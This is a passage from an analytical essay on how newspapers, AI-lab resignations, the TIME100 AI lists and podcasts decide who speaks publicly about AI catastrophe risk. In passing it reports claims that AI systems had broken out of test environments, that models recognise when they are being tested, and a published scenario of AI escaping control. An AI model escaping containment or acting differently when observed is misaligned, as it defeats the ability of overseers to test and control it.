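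The study records who wrote and whose work an editor printed, so it can't show that people who understand computers are not worried. A computer scientist who feared extinction but disliked writing for newspapers would not appear in it. Bruinsma and colleagues note that long-term risk seemed to matter more to AI developers and computer scientists in the United States. The study is more useful for showing how few people it takes to represent a position in a national press. One persistent mathematician can come to represent a concern without any editor having chosen him or her to do so.

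Opinion pages do allow replies, and the Swedish sample also contains one. On February 18, 2023, Göteborgs-Posten printed an article accusing leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later it printed a reply whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Moa Johansson, a co-author of the study, also co-wrote the reply; she disclosed this, and another coder classified the article. The newspaper published both views, but readers had to see it on both days to know that.

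### Did the author write it?

A well-argued article seems to be some evidence of ability, since someone who can explain a difficult case in a thousand words has probably understood it. But this depends on that person having written the article. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 44,803 opinion pieces from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI produced a text. The pieces covered all subjects, and more than half were about politics and government.

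Pangram flagged 4.56 per cent of opinion pieces from June to September 2025 as partly or wholly AI-generated, compared with 0.71 per cent of news articles in the same newspapers. The rate for regular columnists was below 0.5 per cent. It was highest for the politicians, executives and scientists whom editors invite as guest writers because of what they have done elsewhere. Science and technology had the highest rate of any topic, with 9 per cent of opinion pieces flagged in 2025.

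The detector can be wrong, and two of the paper's authors developed it. But it flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when few people had access to AI writing tools, so false alarms seem to be rare. The bigger limitation is that Russell and colleagues can't tell whether the AI tidied the grammar or supplied the argument in the 86.5 per cent of flagged opinion pieces that mixed human and AI text.

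Most opinion pieces passed the test, and aides have long drafted politicians' articles. Still, while a fluent guest piece remains good evidence of what the guest is willing to sign, it is weaker evidence of the guest's ability than it was in 2021.

### Leaving as a news event

Reporters need an event to write about, and an opinion piece may not provide one. A resignation gives them a date, a person and a conflict with a powerful company, and they can report the warning along with it. Three departures show how differently this can work.

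Geoffrey Hinton was already famous among computer scientists when he left Google in May 2023. Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Hinton told the New York Times he had once thought general AI was decades away but had since shortened his estimate. His departure turned an authority on neural networks into someone reporters asked about the end of humanity.

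Daniel Kokotajlo was not well known when he left OpenAI in 2024. He had trained in philosophy and spent about two years in the company's governance division. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising OpenAI, although he risked losing shares he had already earned. OpenAI later dropped the threat to take them back. He then helped to organise a group of current and former employees who accused the company of recklessness, and the New York Times reported their complaint. His resignation got people to listen to him, and he now leads the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop and escape control. The scenario includes dated claims that readers can check.

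Jacob Coxon was 27 and almost unknown when he announced on X on September 8, 2026, that he was leaving Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, after four months. He had joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on its GPT-4o model before moving to Anthropic. His field was pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, when it learns from an enormous quantity of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than any human. The post had over 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

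Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* describes the publicity around Coxon's post. He had given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted. By the following day he had a Wikipedia article, which requires significant coverage in independent sources, and interviews with Wired and TIME soon followed. That Sunday he appeared on ABC's political programme *This Week*. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the post with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same bill. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, added the resignation to its monitor of AI incidents and hazards with the entry *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). Less than a month after the post, the Speaker of the New York City Council asked Coxon to testify at a hearing alongside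 representatives of large AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

Reporters differed in how they described the researcher who resigned from Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, called him an engineer. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) called him "a former safety researcher", although he wrote in his own post that he had done pre-training research. The slip matters because it credits him with expertise in safety, which would most strengthen his warning. He may well have that expertise, but his job title doesn't show it.

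Experience in safety doesn't explain who drew the largest audience. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future systems, resigned in May 2024 with a similar message and got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, got about one million in 48 hours. Coxon, whose audience was roughly 18 times Leike's and 110 times Sharma's, told Wired that the difference was basically a matter of timing, since AI systems had recently broken out of their test environments. Lichtenberg adds that the public had turned against data centres in the meantime.

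Lichtenberg also describes an information cascade, in which people endorse something because they see that many others have. An arbitrary event, such as an early share by a large account, can start one. The post's 110 million views therefore represent far fewer than 110 million separate judgments, just as editors who copy one another's choice of expert are not judging separately. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience isn't evidence for or against Coxon.

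### What his colleagues confirmed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, who said that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. A third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

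Coxon's most quoted claim was that people in the laboratories believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger and Marks's support is strong evidence that people there believe this, because both are direct witnesses. It is much weaker evidence that the belief is true, because three colleagues from one company, who read the same internal reports and talk to each other every day, provide less evidence than three strangers would. The headline of Forlini (2026), *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, presented Coxon's report of a belief as a forecast. Coxon may well hold the forecast too, but his colleagues' confirmation only partly supports it.

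Hubinger's statement became less tentative when it was reported. He had written that Anthropic was trying its best, did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reported that the company "is not on a path to finding one". The same article was careful to describe the number as a personal estimate, not a measurement. Queally (2026) quotes a follow-up statement, citing Anthropic's latest risk report, that the risk from present models is low and that the worry is about future systems that improve themselves. A reader who saw only the words "kill all humans" could easily have thought that the danger came from the chatbots they already use.

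### What does giving up a job prove?

People who defend Coxon often point to what he gave up. Economists call an act a costly signal when it would be too expensive for somebody who was only pretending. Let Q be the act of quitting in public and S the claim that the person is sincere. The weight that quitting lends to sincerity is

P(Q | S) / P(Q | not S)

A cynic would rather stay and get rich, so the more money a person loses by leaving, the smaller the lower term and the larger the ratio. Now let F be the claim that the person's forecast is right:

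P(Q | F) / P(Q | not F)

Someone who honestly expects a catastrophe will resign whether or not one is coming. The case for listening to those who resign therefore depends on whether people inside the laboratories are more likely to become alarmed when the danger is real. If they aren't, such resignations are about equally likely with or without a coming catastrophe, and so provide little evidence of one.

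Coxon made a financial sacrifice by resigning, though a smaller one than some accounts suggested. Anthropic employees must stay six months before any of their stock vests, or becomes theirs, and he left two months short of that, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Forlini writes that he gave up his shares, but strictly he gave up only the prospect of them. That prospect was probably worth a lot, because a stock-market flotation that could value the company at $2 trillion was weeks away. He still held equity in OpenAI, which he had criticised just as harshly. Hinton, by contrast, left late in a long career, and Axios presumes that people who left Google earlier had already collected their stock. Kokotajlo arguably took the clearest risk of the three, because the shares he stood to lose had already vested.

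Fame makes up for some of the lost money. Gizmodo remarked that Coxon would have more career options than he did a week earlier, and he himself mentioned independent commentary or work for an auditing body. He told ABC News that he had not been hoping for a big response, and few people could have planned for 110 million views. But the exclusive he arranged beforehand suggests that he wanted some attention, which is not a fault, since a warning is useless if nobody hears it.

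People who resign are also supposed to bring inside knowledge, but Coxon offered little. He told Axios that models recognise when someone is testing them and that this was now "just a daily fact" of working with them. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to race would do in future. That is hard to reconcile with his statement that neither company was acting responsibly, unless he thinks racing is itself irresponsible, which seems to be his view.

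The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting" because he gave no specific instances of negligence that anyone could correct. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, since he had revealed nothing non-public about their practices. Forlini largely agrees with them, but thinks that a resignation with few details may still make it easier for other researchers to speak. Their criticism of this post seems right, because a person's access is valuable to the public when he discloses something he learned from it, and otherwise the public has to trust a stranger's judgment.

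Leaving a job doesn't show that someone is good at forecasting. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport, a computer scientist and writer, recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. That engineer had also been an insider and was presumably just as sincere.

Resignations also give a skewed sample of opinion. A researcher who comes to think the danger is small stays in the job, and no programme invites them to discuss it. Resignations can therefore show that some insiders are frightened, but not how many. Statements from people who stayed partly correct for this. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The letter is better evidence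 of opinion inside the industry than any single resignation, though signing it doesn't commit anyone to a view about extinction. Marks's remark about senior staff would be better evidence still if somebody had measured what it describes. Even then, many people joined Anthropic because they already worried about AI, so what they saw there can't account for all of their worry.

### Are the warnings marketing?

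Many critics doubt that warnings from inside AI companies are even sincere. They argue that a company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which raises the company's valuation and invites regulation that only large, established firms can afford to follow. Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's IPO.

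Coxon anticipated the objection that his warning was marketing. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, and he later pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from Anthropic's valuation. He also claimed that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press and express fear in private. If the warnings were advertising, one would expect more alarm in public than in private. This is one man's testimony, but Axios says its reporters had talked for months with dozens of people inside the companies, who sounded increasingly spooked. Axios concedes in the same article that such vague warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise".

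Marketing is also a poor explanation for warnings from people who have left AI companies, particularly Hinton, who had given up his job at the company whose products his warnings might have promoted. It fits serving executives better, though even their warnings may have effects that don't match their motives. A sincere warning may impress investors, and one meant as marketing may lead to a law the company dislikes. After Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, neither of which a company would be likely to want from its marketing.

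Newport is as angry with the companies as any of these critics, but he rejects the commercial explanation. He thinks the companies are acting against their market interest, because most of what customers want doesn't require the powerful, unsupervised agents that frighten people. He guesses that they are driven by an ideology of technological salvation, in which superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. If so, Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, and an outsider can learn from their sincerity mainly what their community believes. Newport's own view, that agents built on language models cannot by themselves become superintelligent, is also a forecast, and he too published it without an opposing view alongside it.

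## How are lists such as the TIME100 AI made, and what do they measure?

An influence list names the people its editors say matter most in a field, with a short profile of each. Readers can check the argument in an opinion piece for mistakes, but they can only accept or reject the editors' view that somebody on a list matters. The best-known list of this kind in AI is the TIME100 AI, which TIME has published every year since September 2023. Its letters to readers partly explain how the editors chose the names.

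### How the editors get to 100

For the first edition, TIME's editors and reporters spent months collecting recommendations from dozens of sources. They cut hundreds of nominations to 100 and interviewed nearly everyone they chose. Naina Bajekal, who led the work, said they wanted industry leaders, people outside the companies who were grappling with ethical questions, and innovators around the world applying AI to social problems.

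The letter mentions no scores or weights. The legal scholar Richard Posner once ranked public intellectuals by counting their mentions and citations, but TIME's editors relied on judgment. They were also choosing a group, so a musician could get a place partly because the group already had plenty of chief executives.

According to the Philippine newspaper Daily Tribune, the 2023 list included 43 corporate leaders and founders, and 41 women and nonbinary people. In the Reuters Institute's sample of the most cited AI academics, only 6 per cent were women. The two groups are not directly comparable, but such a wide gap suggests that the editors wanted variety. That is a reasonable aim for a magazine, but it means that whether someone is chosen depends on who else is on the list.

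In the second year, the editors still interviewed their sources, but TIME (2024) says they also consulted members of the 2023 list to find "the best new additions to our community of AI leaders". These members know the field and may notice an important researcher long before a journalist does. But people tend to recommend those whose work they know, often from the same companies, universities and conferences. For the third edition, TIME (2025) says it asked industry leaders and dozens of expert sources for recommendations.

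The State of AI (2026), a commentary on the fourth edition, reports much the same method and objects that it partly measures whom people in the field want recognised. It adds that a process that starts by asking prominent people for names will probably miss whoever matters most the following year.

Of the 100 people on the 2024 list, 91 had not been on the first. The nine who stayed were Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio, Demis Hassabis, Jensen Huang, Jan Leike, Eric Schmidt, Mustafa Suleyman and Ilya Sutskever. TIME called the turnover a sign of how quickly the field was changing, but it is a weak sign because much of the turnover came from the editors' search for "new additions".

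In 2025, TIME (2025) said that only 16 of that year's honorees had appeared before. The first three editions therefore named

100 + 91 + 84 = 275

different people. If each list really held the 100 most influential people in AI, 91 of them fell out of the top 100 within a single year. It is much easier to believe that the editors wanted a fresh list.

Readers can therefore infer very little from a person's absence from the list. Geoffrey Hinton was on the 2023 list but not the one published in September 2024, about a month before he won the Nobel Prize. Elon Musk and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has warned for years about losing control of AI, were also dropped in 2024. Both returned in TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025* (2025).

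### The missing chief executives

Complaints about the list usually contrast an executive who was left out with an actor who was included. In 2024, TweakTown's *TIME's most 100 influential people in AI list doesn't include Elon Musk* objected that the list included Scarlett Johansson but not Musk, and blamed politics. It also wrongly said that Altman and Mark Zuckerberg were missing. Musk was back on the list the next year, which makes the political explanation hard to believe.

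The 2026 list drew the same complaint. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang and Lisa Su snubbed by TIME's 2026 list* (2026) objected that the list included Paris Hilton and Ben Affleck but not the heads of Nvidia and AMD, which design the chips AI runs on. Gizmodo's *Guess Who Didn't Make Time's Top 100 People in AI List* pointed out that Zuckerberg and Hassabis were missing too. Only months earlier, TIME had included Huang, Zuckerberg and Hassabis among "the architects of AI", its Person of the Year for 2025.

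TIME had reasons for choosing the two celebrities. Affleck founded a company that makes AI tools for film production, which Netflix bought for a reported $587 million. Hilton had campaigned against nonconsensual sexual images. But these facts don't make either of them more influential in AI than the head of Nvidia, and probably no one at TIME thinks they do.

The editors' preference for new names probably explains part of this, since Huang had been on all three earlier lists. But they kept Altman and Dario Amodei, who have been on all four, and an outsider can't tell why they didn't also keep Huang.

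Readers who treat the list as data can reach opposite conclusions from it. In *Time назвал 100 самых влиятельных людей в сфере ИИ*, published on the Russian site Lifehacker, Вильтовский (2026) took the absence of Huang, Zuckerberg and others to show that attention had moved from suppliers of computing power to developers of applications. The State of AI described the Leaders section as full of people who own physical things, such as Larry Ellison of Oracle, Hock Tan of the chip company Broadcom and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Both descriptions fit some of the names, and a list of 100 people chosen for variety can appear to show several trends.

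### Who was there because of catastrophe?

The first two editions allow a rough count of the people TIME named chiefly for work on AI catastrophe. The count starts from the role TIME printed beside each name. It includes people who worked for an organisation or company team whose main task was to study or reduce severe dangers from advanced AI. It also includes a former employee whose public role was mostly to warn about those dangers. It leaves out scientists who became famous for building AI, and executives who had signed the extinction statement, because TIME would have listed those executives anyway.

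By this rule there were seven such people in 2023 and eight in 2024:

| Person | Edition | Role printed by TIME | Known earlier for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2023 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Online essays on rationality and AI |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Tests of what language models know |
| Jess Whittlestone | 2023 | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Academic work on AI ethics and policy |
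| Max Tegmark | 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Cosmology |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | Alignment Research Center | Methods of training AI on human feedback |
| Ian Hogarth | 2023 | UK Frontier AI Taskforce | Technology investment |
| Jan Leike | 2023, 2024 | Safety teams at OpenAI, then Anthropic | Research on training AI from human feedback |
| Beth Barnes | 2024 | METR, which tests AI models | Safety research at OpenAI |
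| Katja Grace | 2024 | AI Impacts | Surveys of AI researchers |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2024 | Formerly OpenAI | Little, before he resigned |
| Geoffrey Irving | 2024 | UK AI Safety Institute | Safety research at OpenAI and DeepMind |
| Jade Leung | 2024 | UK AI Safety Institute | AI governance at OpenAI |
| Elizabeth Kelly | 2024 | US AI Safety Institute | Economic policy at the White House |
| Matt Clifford | 2024 | UK AI Safety Institute's advisory board | Start-up investment |

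Several of them had done technical research on AI systems, while others came from policy, investment or physics, but TIME gives them all the same honour. Leike and Christiano are probably better sources than Kelly or Hogarth on how a model might come to deceive its trainers, though Kelly may know better what a government can do about it.

The totals depend on the rule for whom to count. Adding Hinton, Bengio and Russell, who had become prominent for their warnings after long careers in AI, raises the 2023 figure to ten. Adding Bengio to the 2024 count raises it from eight to nine. Four of the original eight held positions connected with government safety institutes, which also work on issues other than catastrophe, and excluding them leaves four. Borderline cases in 2024 include Helen Toner, who had been on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman, and Scott Wiener, a California state senator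 who had written a bill on catastrophic harm from AI.

By the same rule, TIME named nobody in either year chiefly for doubting that AI will cause a catastrophe. This is partly because the rule counts job titles. Donors and governments will pay people to work full-time on preventing a disaster, but almost nobody is employed to argue that one won't happen, so skeptics, meaning people who think AI catastrophe unlikely or too speculative to guide policy, usually earn their living from something else.

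The first list, in 2023, included eight prominent skeptics, about as many as the people on it who were employed to prevent a catastrophe. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, the investor Marc Andreessen and the computer scientist Andrew Ng had dismissed fears of extinction or called them greatly exaggerated. The linguist Emily Bender and the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had criticised the letter calling for a pause because, in their view, it drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton had made a similar criticism.

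All eight were gone in 2024. This looks like a purge, but it isn't good evidence of one, because nearly everyone was gone. If the nine people who stayed had been drawn at random from the first list, the chance that none of the eight would be among them is

(91/100) × (90/99) × … × (84/93) ≈ 0.46

Six of the seven people in the safety group disappeared as well.

The newcomers show better what the editors were looking for. Seven of the 91 worked on severe risks, and none was known mainly for disputing those risks. Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face had questioned the attention given to extinction risk, but TIME listed her for her work on AI and the climate.

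Events explain much of this difference. After the first list, Britain and the United States created safety institutes, and several senior safety researchers left OpenAI. The 2024 letter mentions these departures. An editor covering the year's news will find new people who warn about AI risk more easily than new skeptics.

The 2024 credits disclose that two of the 13 reporters, Harry Booth and Tharin Pillay, had joined TIME through the Tarbell fellowship for early-career journalists. The fellowship's main funder, Open Philanthropy, was also one of the largest funders of work on AI catastrophe, and its president, Cari Tuna, was on the list. TIME said that it kept its editorial independence, and nothing suggests otherwise. The project also had separate editors.

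In the later editions, some of the people warning about AI were famous for other reasons. Sam Jacobs, TIME's editor-in-chief, named Pope Leo XIV among those giving warnings in 2025, alongside Bengio and Clara Chappaz, a French minister. The 2026 list includes Senator Bernie Sanders, who told TIME that superintelligence development should stop. The State of AI contrasts such critics, who have institutions behind them, with the worried researchers of 2023. Sanders's presence suggests that the concern has gained political weight, but it doesn't strengthen the technical case for that concern.

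LeCun was also back on the list in 2026. His profile reports his view that making language models larger will never produce human-level intelligence. By then he too had an institution behind his doubts, an AI company he founded after leaving Meta. The company had raised $1.03 billion, according to the profile.

### Dinners, sponsors and press releases

TIME makes money from the list in ways other than selling magazines. In October 2023 it held a dinner in San Francisco for more than 60 guests to honour women working on AI, some of whom were on the first list. Meta presented the evening, according to TIME's *Celebrating top women working on artificial intelligence* (2023). TIME later gathered people from the list in Dubai.

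The 2025 dinner had four corporate partners: PepsiCo, the consultancy Cognizant, the investment firm General Catalyst and the chip company Qualcomm. Cognizant's chief executive, Ravi Kumar S, and Qualcomm's, Cristiano Amon, were both on that year's list. In 2026 the sponsors were Deloitte, Booking.com and, again, Cognizant. The chief executives of Cognizant, Booking Holdings and Deloitte's consulting business were announced as speakers for that September's dinner, alongside people from the list.

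We found no evidence that sponsors choose the names. The overlap in 2025 could have innocent explanations. Both companies are large and sell AI products or services, and a company may be more willing to pay for the dinner if its chief executive is about to be honoured. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026) includes none of the 2026 sponsors' chief executives among its Leaders or Innovators, where one would expect to find them if sponsorship bought places.

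The State of AI, which also saw no sign of interference, makes the more modest and more convincing criticism that TIME has built a business on bringing the AI industry together, and the list supplies the guests. Even without instructions from a sponsor, an editor can see that an event with chief executives is easier to sell than one with obscure researchers. This incentive doesn't exclude critics, since the 2026 list includes Sanders and A.G. Sulzberger, whose New York Times is suing OpenAI.

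TIME has other links to the companies it covers. In its 2023 letter, TIME disclosed that its owners, Marc and Lynne Benioff, had invested in AI start-ups, as had Salesforce, the software company Marc Benioff runs, in AI companies. TIME said it disclosed the investments where relevant. A Salesforce executive was on each of the first three lists: Clara Shih, Silvio Savarese and Adam Evans. Readers should know about the ownership, although all three may have been chosen on merit, since Salesforce is a large seller of business AI.

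By 2025 TIME was also a business partner of the industry. In that year's letter, Jacobs credited partnerships with AI companies such as OpenAI with helping to make TIME one of the most cited sources on services like ChatGPT. TIME had also launched AI-made audio briefings with Scale AI, which prepares data for training models. Altman's place on the list isn't evidence that the OpenAI deal influenced anybody, because any sensible list would include him. Any effect would be more likely to appear in the last few choices, but the letters don't name the people who just missed.

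Employers and universities then publicize the selections, repeating the judgment of the same few editors. On the day TIME published the 2026 list, the Chinese robot maker AgiBot announced that its founder was on it, and Shutterstock did the same for its director of AI and data science. Princeton University's *TIME magazine's TIME100 artificial intelligence list honors six Princetonians* (2023) features a professor, a doctoral student and four alumni, one of whom had been a graduate student there in 2008-2009.

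### Twelve men in the New York Times

In December 2023, three months after TIME's first list, the New York Times published "Who's Who Behind the Dawn of the Modern Artificial Intelligence Movement". It named 12 people: Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Hinton, Musk, Yudkowsky, Zuckerberg, Bill Gates, Reid Hoffman, Satya Nadella, Larry Page and Peter Thiel.

All of them are men, and critics complained immediately. One obvious omission was Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who led the creation of ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures. The success of neural networks on ImageNet in 2012 did much to start the current AI boom. TIME had included Li on its list in September.

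The list accompanied the newspaper's reporting on how a small group of rich men and scientists came to found the leading AI companies, a story in which women had few of the main parts. The newspaper could defend the list on those grounds, but the headline was about the people behind a whole movement. That movement relied on ImageNet, so it owes more to Li than to several of the investors on the list.

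Seven of the twelve had also been on TIME's 2023 list. The lists differ mostly because their editors had different aims. TIME's editors wanted 100 people from many countries and occupations, and about two-fifths of those they chose were women or nonbinary. The editors of the list of twelve wanted the founders of an industry and chose no women. Both lists described the same field in the same autumn, so neither proportion can measure who mattered in it.

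The lists also treated catastrophe differently. Yudkowsky was one of 100 people in TIME, but one of only 12 in the New York Times. He belonged in the newspaper's story because he was an important influence on some of the people who built AI. Several founders of AI companies had read him or met one another through his circle. That influence didn't make him one of the dozen leading authorities on AI, but a reader who knew only the shorter list could easily have concluded that he was.

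### How a list can change its subject

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how public evaluation affects people and institutions. *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) examines how the annual U.S. News & World Report rankings affected American law schools, drawing partly on interviews with deans and other staff. Espeland and Sauder call it "reactivity" when people change their behaviour because they are being measured.

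They describe two mechanisms, one of which is the self-fulfilling prophecy. Part of a law school's rank came from surveys asking academics and lawyers about its reputation, and many of those people knew little about most of the schools except their past ranks. Good applicants also preferred higher-ranked schools. A small difference in rank, perhaps one that meant nothing at first, could in time become a real difference in students and money.

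The other mechanism is commensuration, which means converting different qualities into amounts on a single scale. One school may train public defenders well while another produces famous scholars, but a single scale ranks one above the other. Espeland and Sauder found that schools moved resources towards whatever the ranking formula rewarded, and that some manipulated their figures.

Unlike these rankings, the TIME100 AI doesn't rank the hundred people on it against each other, and it has no published formula that a researcher could exploit. Most AI researchers can also ignore TIME, whereas law schools couldn't escape their ranking. So there is less reason to expect people to rearrange their work around the list.

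The idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy applies better here, because a place on the list can lead to further recognition, much as a first press quotation does. If the editors choose one of two equally influential safety researchers, that person may meet a senator's adviser at the dinner, and the following summer TIME may ask them whom to add. After a few years the chosen researcher really is more influential, and the editors' choice looks like good judgment. Something like this seems likely, but nobody has measured it for TIME's list. A fair test would compare people who narrowly made the list with people who narrowly missed it, which would require the editors' shortlists.

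Commensuration is easier to see in The State of AI's comparison of Hilton with Liang Mong Song, co-chief executive of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. Liang's decisions limit what China can manufacture, while Hilton matters because many people hear what she says. The word "influential" covers both, though there is no common unit for comparing her audience with his factories.

Hank Green is an example of someone whose influence comes from his audience. TIME's *Hank Green* (2026) calls him an educator and praises his "wide-ranging, nuanced takes" on AI for 3.2 million YouTube subscribers, including on how much to worry about increasingly powerful language models. He may be very good at this, but he appears under Thinkers, the same heading as Sutskever, who has spent his career building neural networks. When TIME lists people because they are already visible, it makes them more visible, and the list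 becomes partly a measure of media attention.

### Influence is not expertise

TIME has a good answer to most of these criticisms, because it claims only that the people on its list are influential, not that they are experts. Its 2023 letter called them "a map of the relationships and power centers driving the development of AI", and described a mixture of rivals, regulators, artists and executives with flaws as well as insights. The first list included the musician Grimes, and nobody supposes that she has special knowledge of whether AI will escape human control.

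This is correct but incomplete. Influence is worth reporting, and a person can be very influential and still be wrong. A list of powerful people would be a bad one if it left out everyone without technical knowledge. Someone trying to predict what governments will do about AI catastrophe should care what Sanders thinks, whether or not he understands how models are trained.

But the defence works better for Leaders than for Thinkers, because it is hard to explain why someone is an influential thinker about AI without implying that their thoughts are worth hearing. The 2024 letter also said that TIME wanted to share the views of the list's members with its readers, which is a reason to choose people with something worth saying.

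The distinction also tends to disappear outside the magazine. A conference programme or news caption has room for "named by TIME as one of the 100 most influential people in AI" but not for the reason. The phrase stands in for years of research on AI systems in Hendrycks's case and a campaign about images in Hilton's. If either of them is introduced this way before a question about human extinction, the audience learns only that TIME's editors thought people were listening to them that year.

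## How do podcasts choose guests and build their standing?

TIME gives most people on its list a short profile, while a podcast host may give one guest three hours. The host, perhaps with a producer, decides whom to invite and what to ask. A reporter who doubts an answer can call another researcher before the story runs, but a host has to respond right away, and often nobody else in the conversation knows the subject as well as the guest.

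Many people never hear the whole conversation. Maddy Crowell, who wrote *The Idiot* (2025), a critique of the podcaster Lex Fridman in the Columbia Journalism Review, discovered him when she was sleeping badly and YouTube suggested a clip of him and a co-founder of OpenAI comparing their sleep schedules. Crowell went on to full episodes, but viewers who stop at the clip know little more than a newspaper reader who has seen one quotation. Clips are also part of the business. *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?*, Liron Shapira's appeal for donations to his podcast about extinction from AI, lists clips and TikTok videos among the work donations fund.

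### How guests get invited

One guest can make a host's career. Fridman, who has a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering and a research post at MIT, started his current podcast in April 2018. The next year he published, as lead author, a disputed study of Tesla's Autopilot claiming that drivers of partly automated cars do not become distracted. Elon Musk invited him to Tesla's headquarters for an interview, which was only the podcast's eighteenth episode. CJR reports that Fridman's audience rose from thousands to millions, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and other technology leaders later came on the show.

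Famous guests bring listeners, and a large audience brings more famous guests. Siobhan McHugh, a podcast scholar at the University of Wollongong in Australia, criticized Fridman to CJR for letting guests show the sides of themselves they want to show, which gets him more important guests. Shapira encourages donors to give by saying that a bigger audience attracts "higher-caliber guests who attract a larger audience".

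Hosts also visit one another's shows. Fridman belongs to a circle of mostly male podcasters who promote each other. Joe Rogan, the most famous of them, gave Fridman a watch during an episode. On a smaller scale, Shapira interviewed Justin Helps, whose science channel Primer has two million subscribers, and lists Primer among the shows that have invited him or worked with him. One video maker told Shapira that he found Doom Debates through an episode with Mike Israetel, who is far better known on YouTube.

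*Mapping the Podcast Ecosystem with the Structured Podcast Research Corpus* (Litterer, Jurgens and Card, 2024) uses the names of hosts and guests to trace which podcasts are linked by the people who appeared on them. It draws on about 1.1 million transcripts of English-language episodes from May and June 2020. The data cover podcasts on every subject and predate ChatGPT. They can show that a guest moved from one show to another, but not whether that person was invited because of a friend's recommendation, a publicist or a good argument.

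When a guest has done well on another podcast, the next host can use the recording to judge them. Mostly it shows that the guest can hold an audience. It also gives the host more to go on than an old newspaper quotation gives a reporter, because it is hard to talk about AI for three hours without revealing something about how one thinks.

### How four hosts test a claim

Fridman has close to five million YouTube subscribers, and his videos have nearly a billion views. His guests in 2025 included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Fridman says he is not a journalist. He asks broad, friendly questions and seldom challenges the answers, and McHugh calls such interviews "glorified PR". When Donald Trump called Kamala Harris a communist in 2024, Fridman objected that many listeners would disagree. Trump changed the word to "Marxist", Fridman replied that her father was the Marxist (which The New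 Yorker found to be false), and the conversation moved on.

CJR's examples come from politics. Fridman should do better on AI because he has worked on it himself, though a host can understand an answer and still not challenge it. Bhaskar Sunkara, the president of The Nation and a former guest, defends the format because people reveal a lot about how they see the world when they talk at length on their own terms. That is a good reason to listen to Hassabis, whose beliefs matter, even if wrong, because of the company he runs, but it is a weaker reason to accept anybody's p(doom).

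The Diary of a CEO, hosted by the British entrepreneur Steven Bartlett, had more than ten million YouTube subscribers by late 2025. That year Bartlett interviewed Geoffrey Hinton in June, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in September, and Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio in December. He asks what a worried listener would ask, such as which jobs will survive, and this gets clear answers but rarely exposes a weak step in an argument. In December 2024 a BBC investigation of 15 of his health episodes counted an average of 14 harmful claims per episode, most of which he barely challenged. Hinton and Bengio are much better qualified than many of the guests on those episodes. Still, regular listeners heard four scientists in seven months warn that AI could destroy humanity. They could easily have taken this for the view of the whole field, though it also reflected Bartlett's choice of guests.

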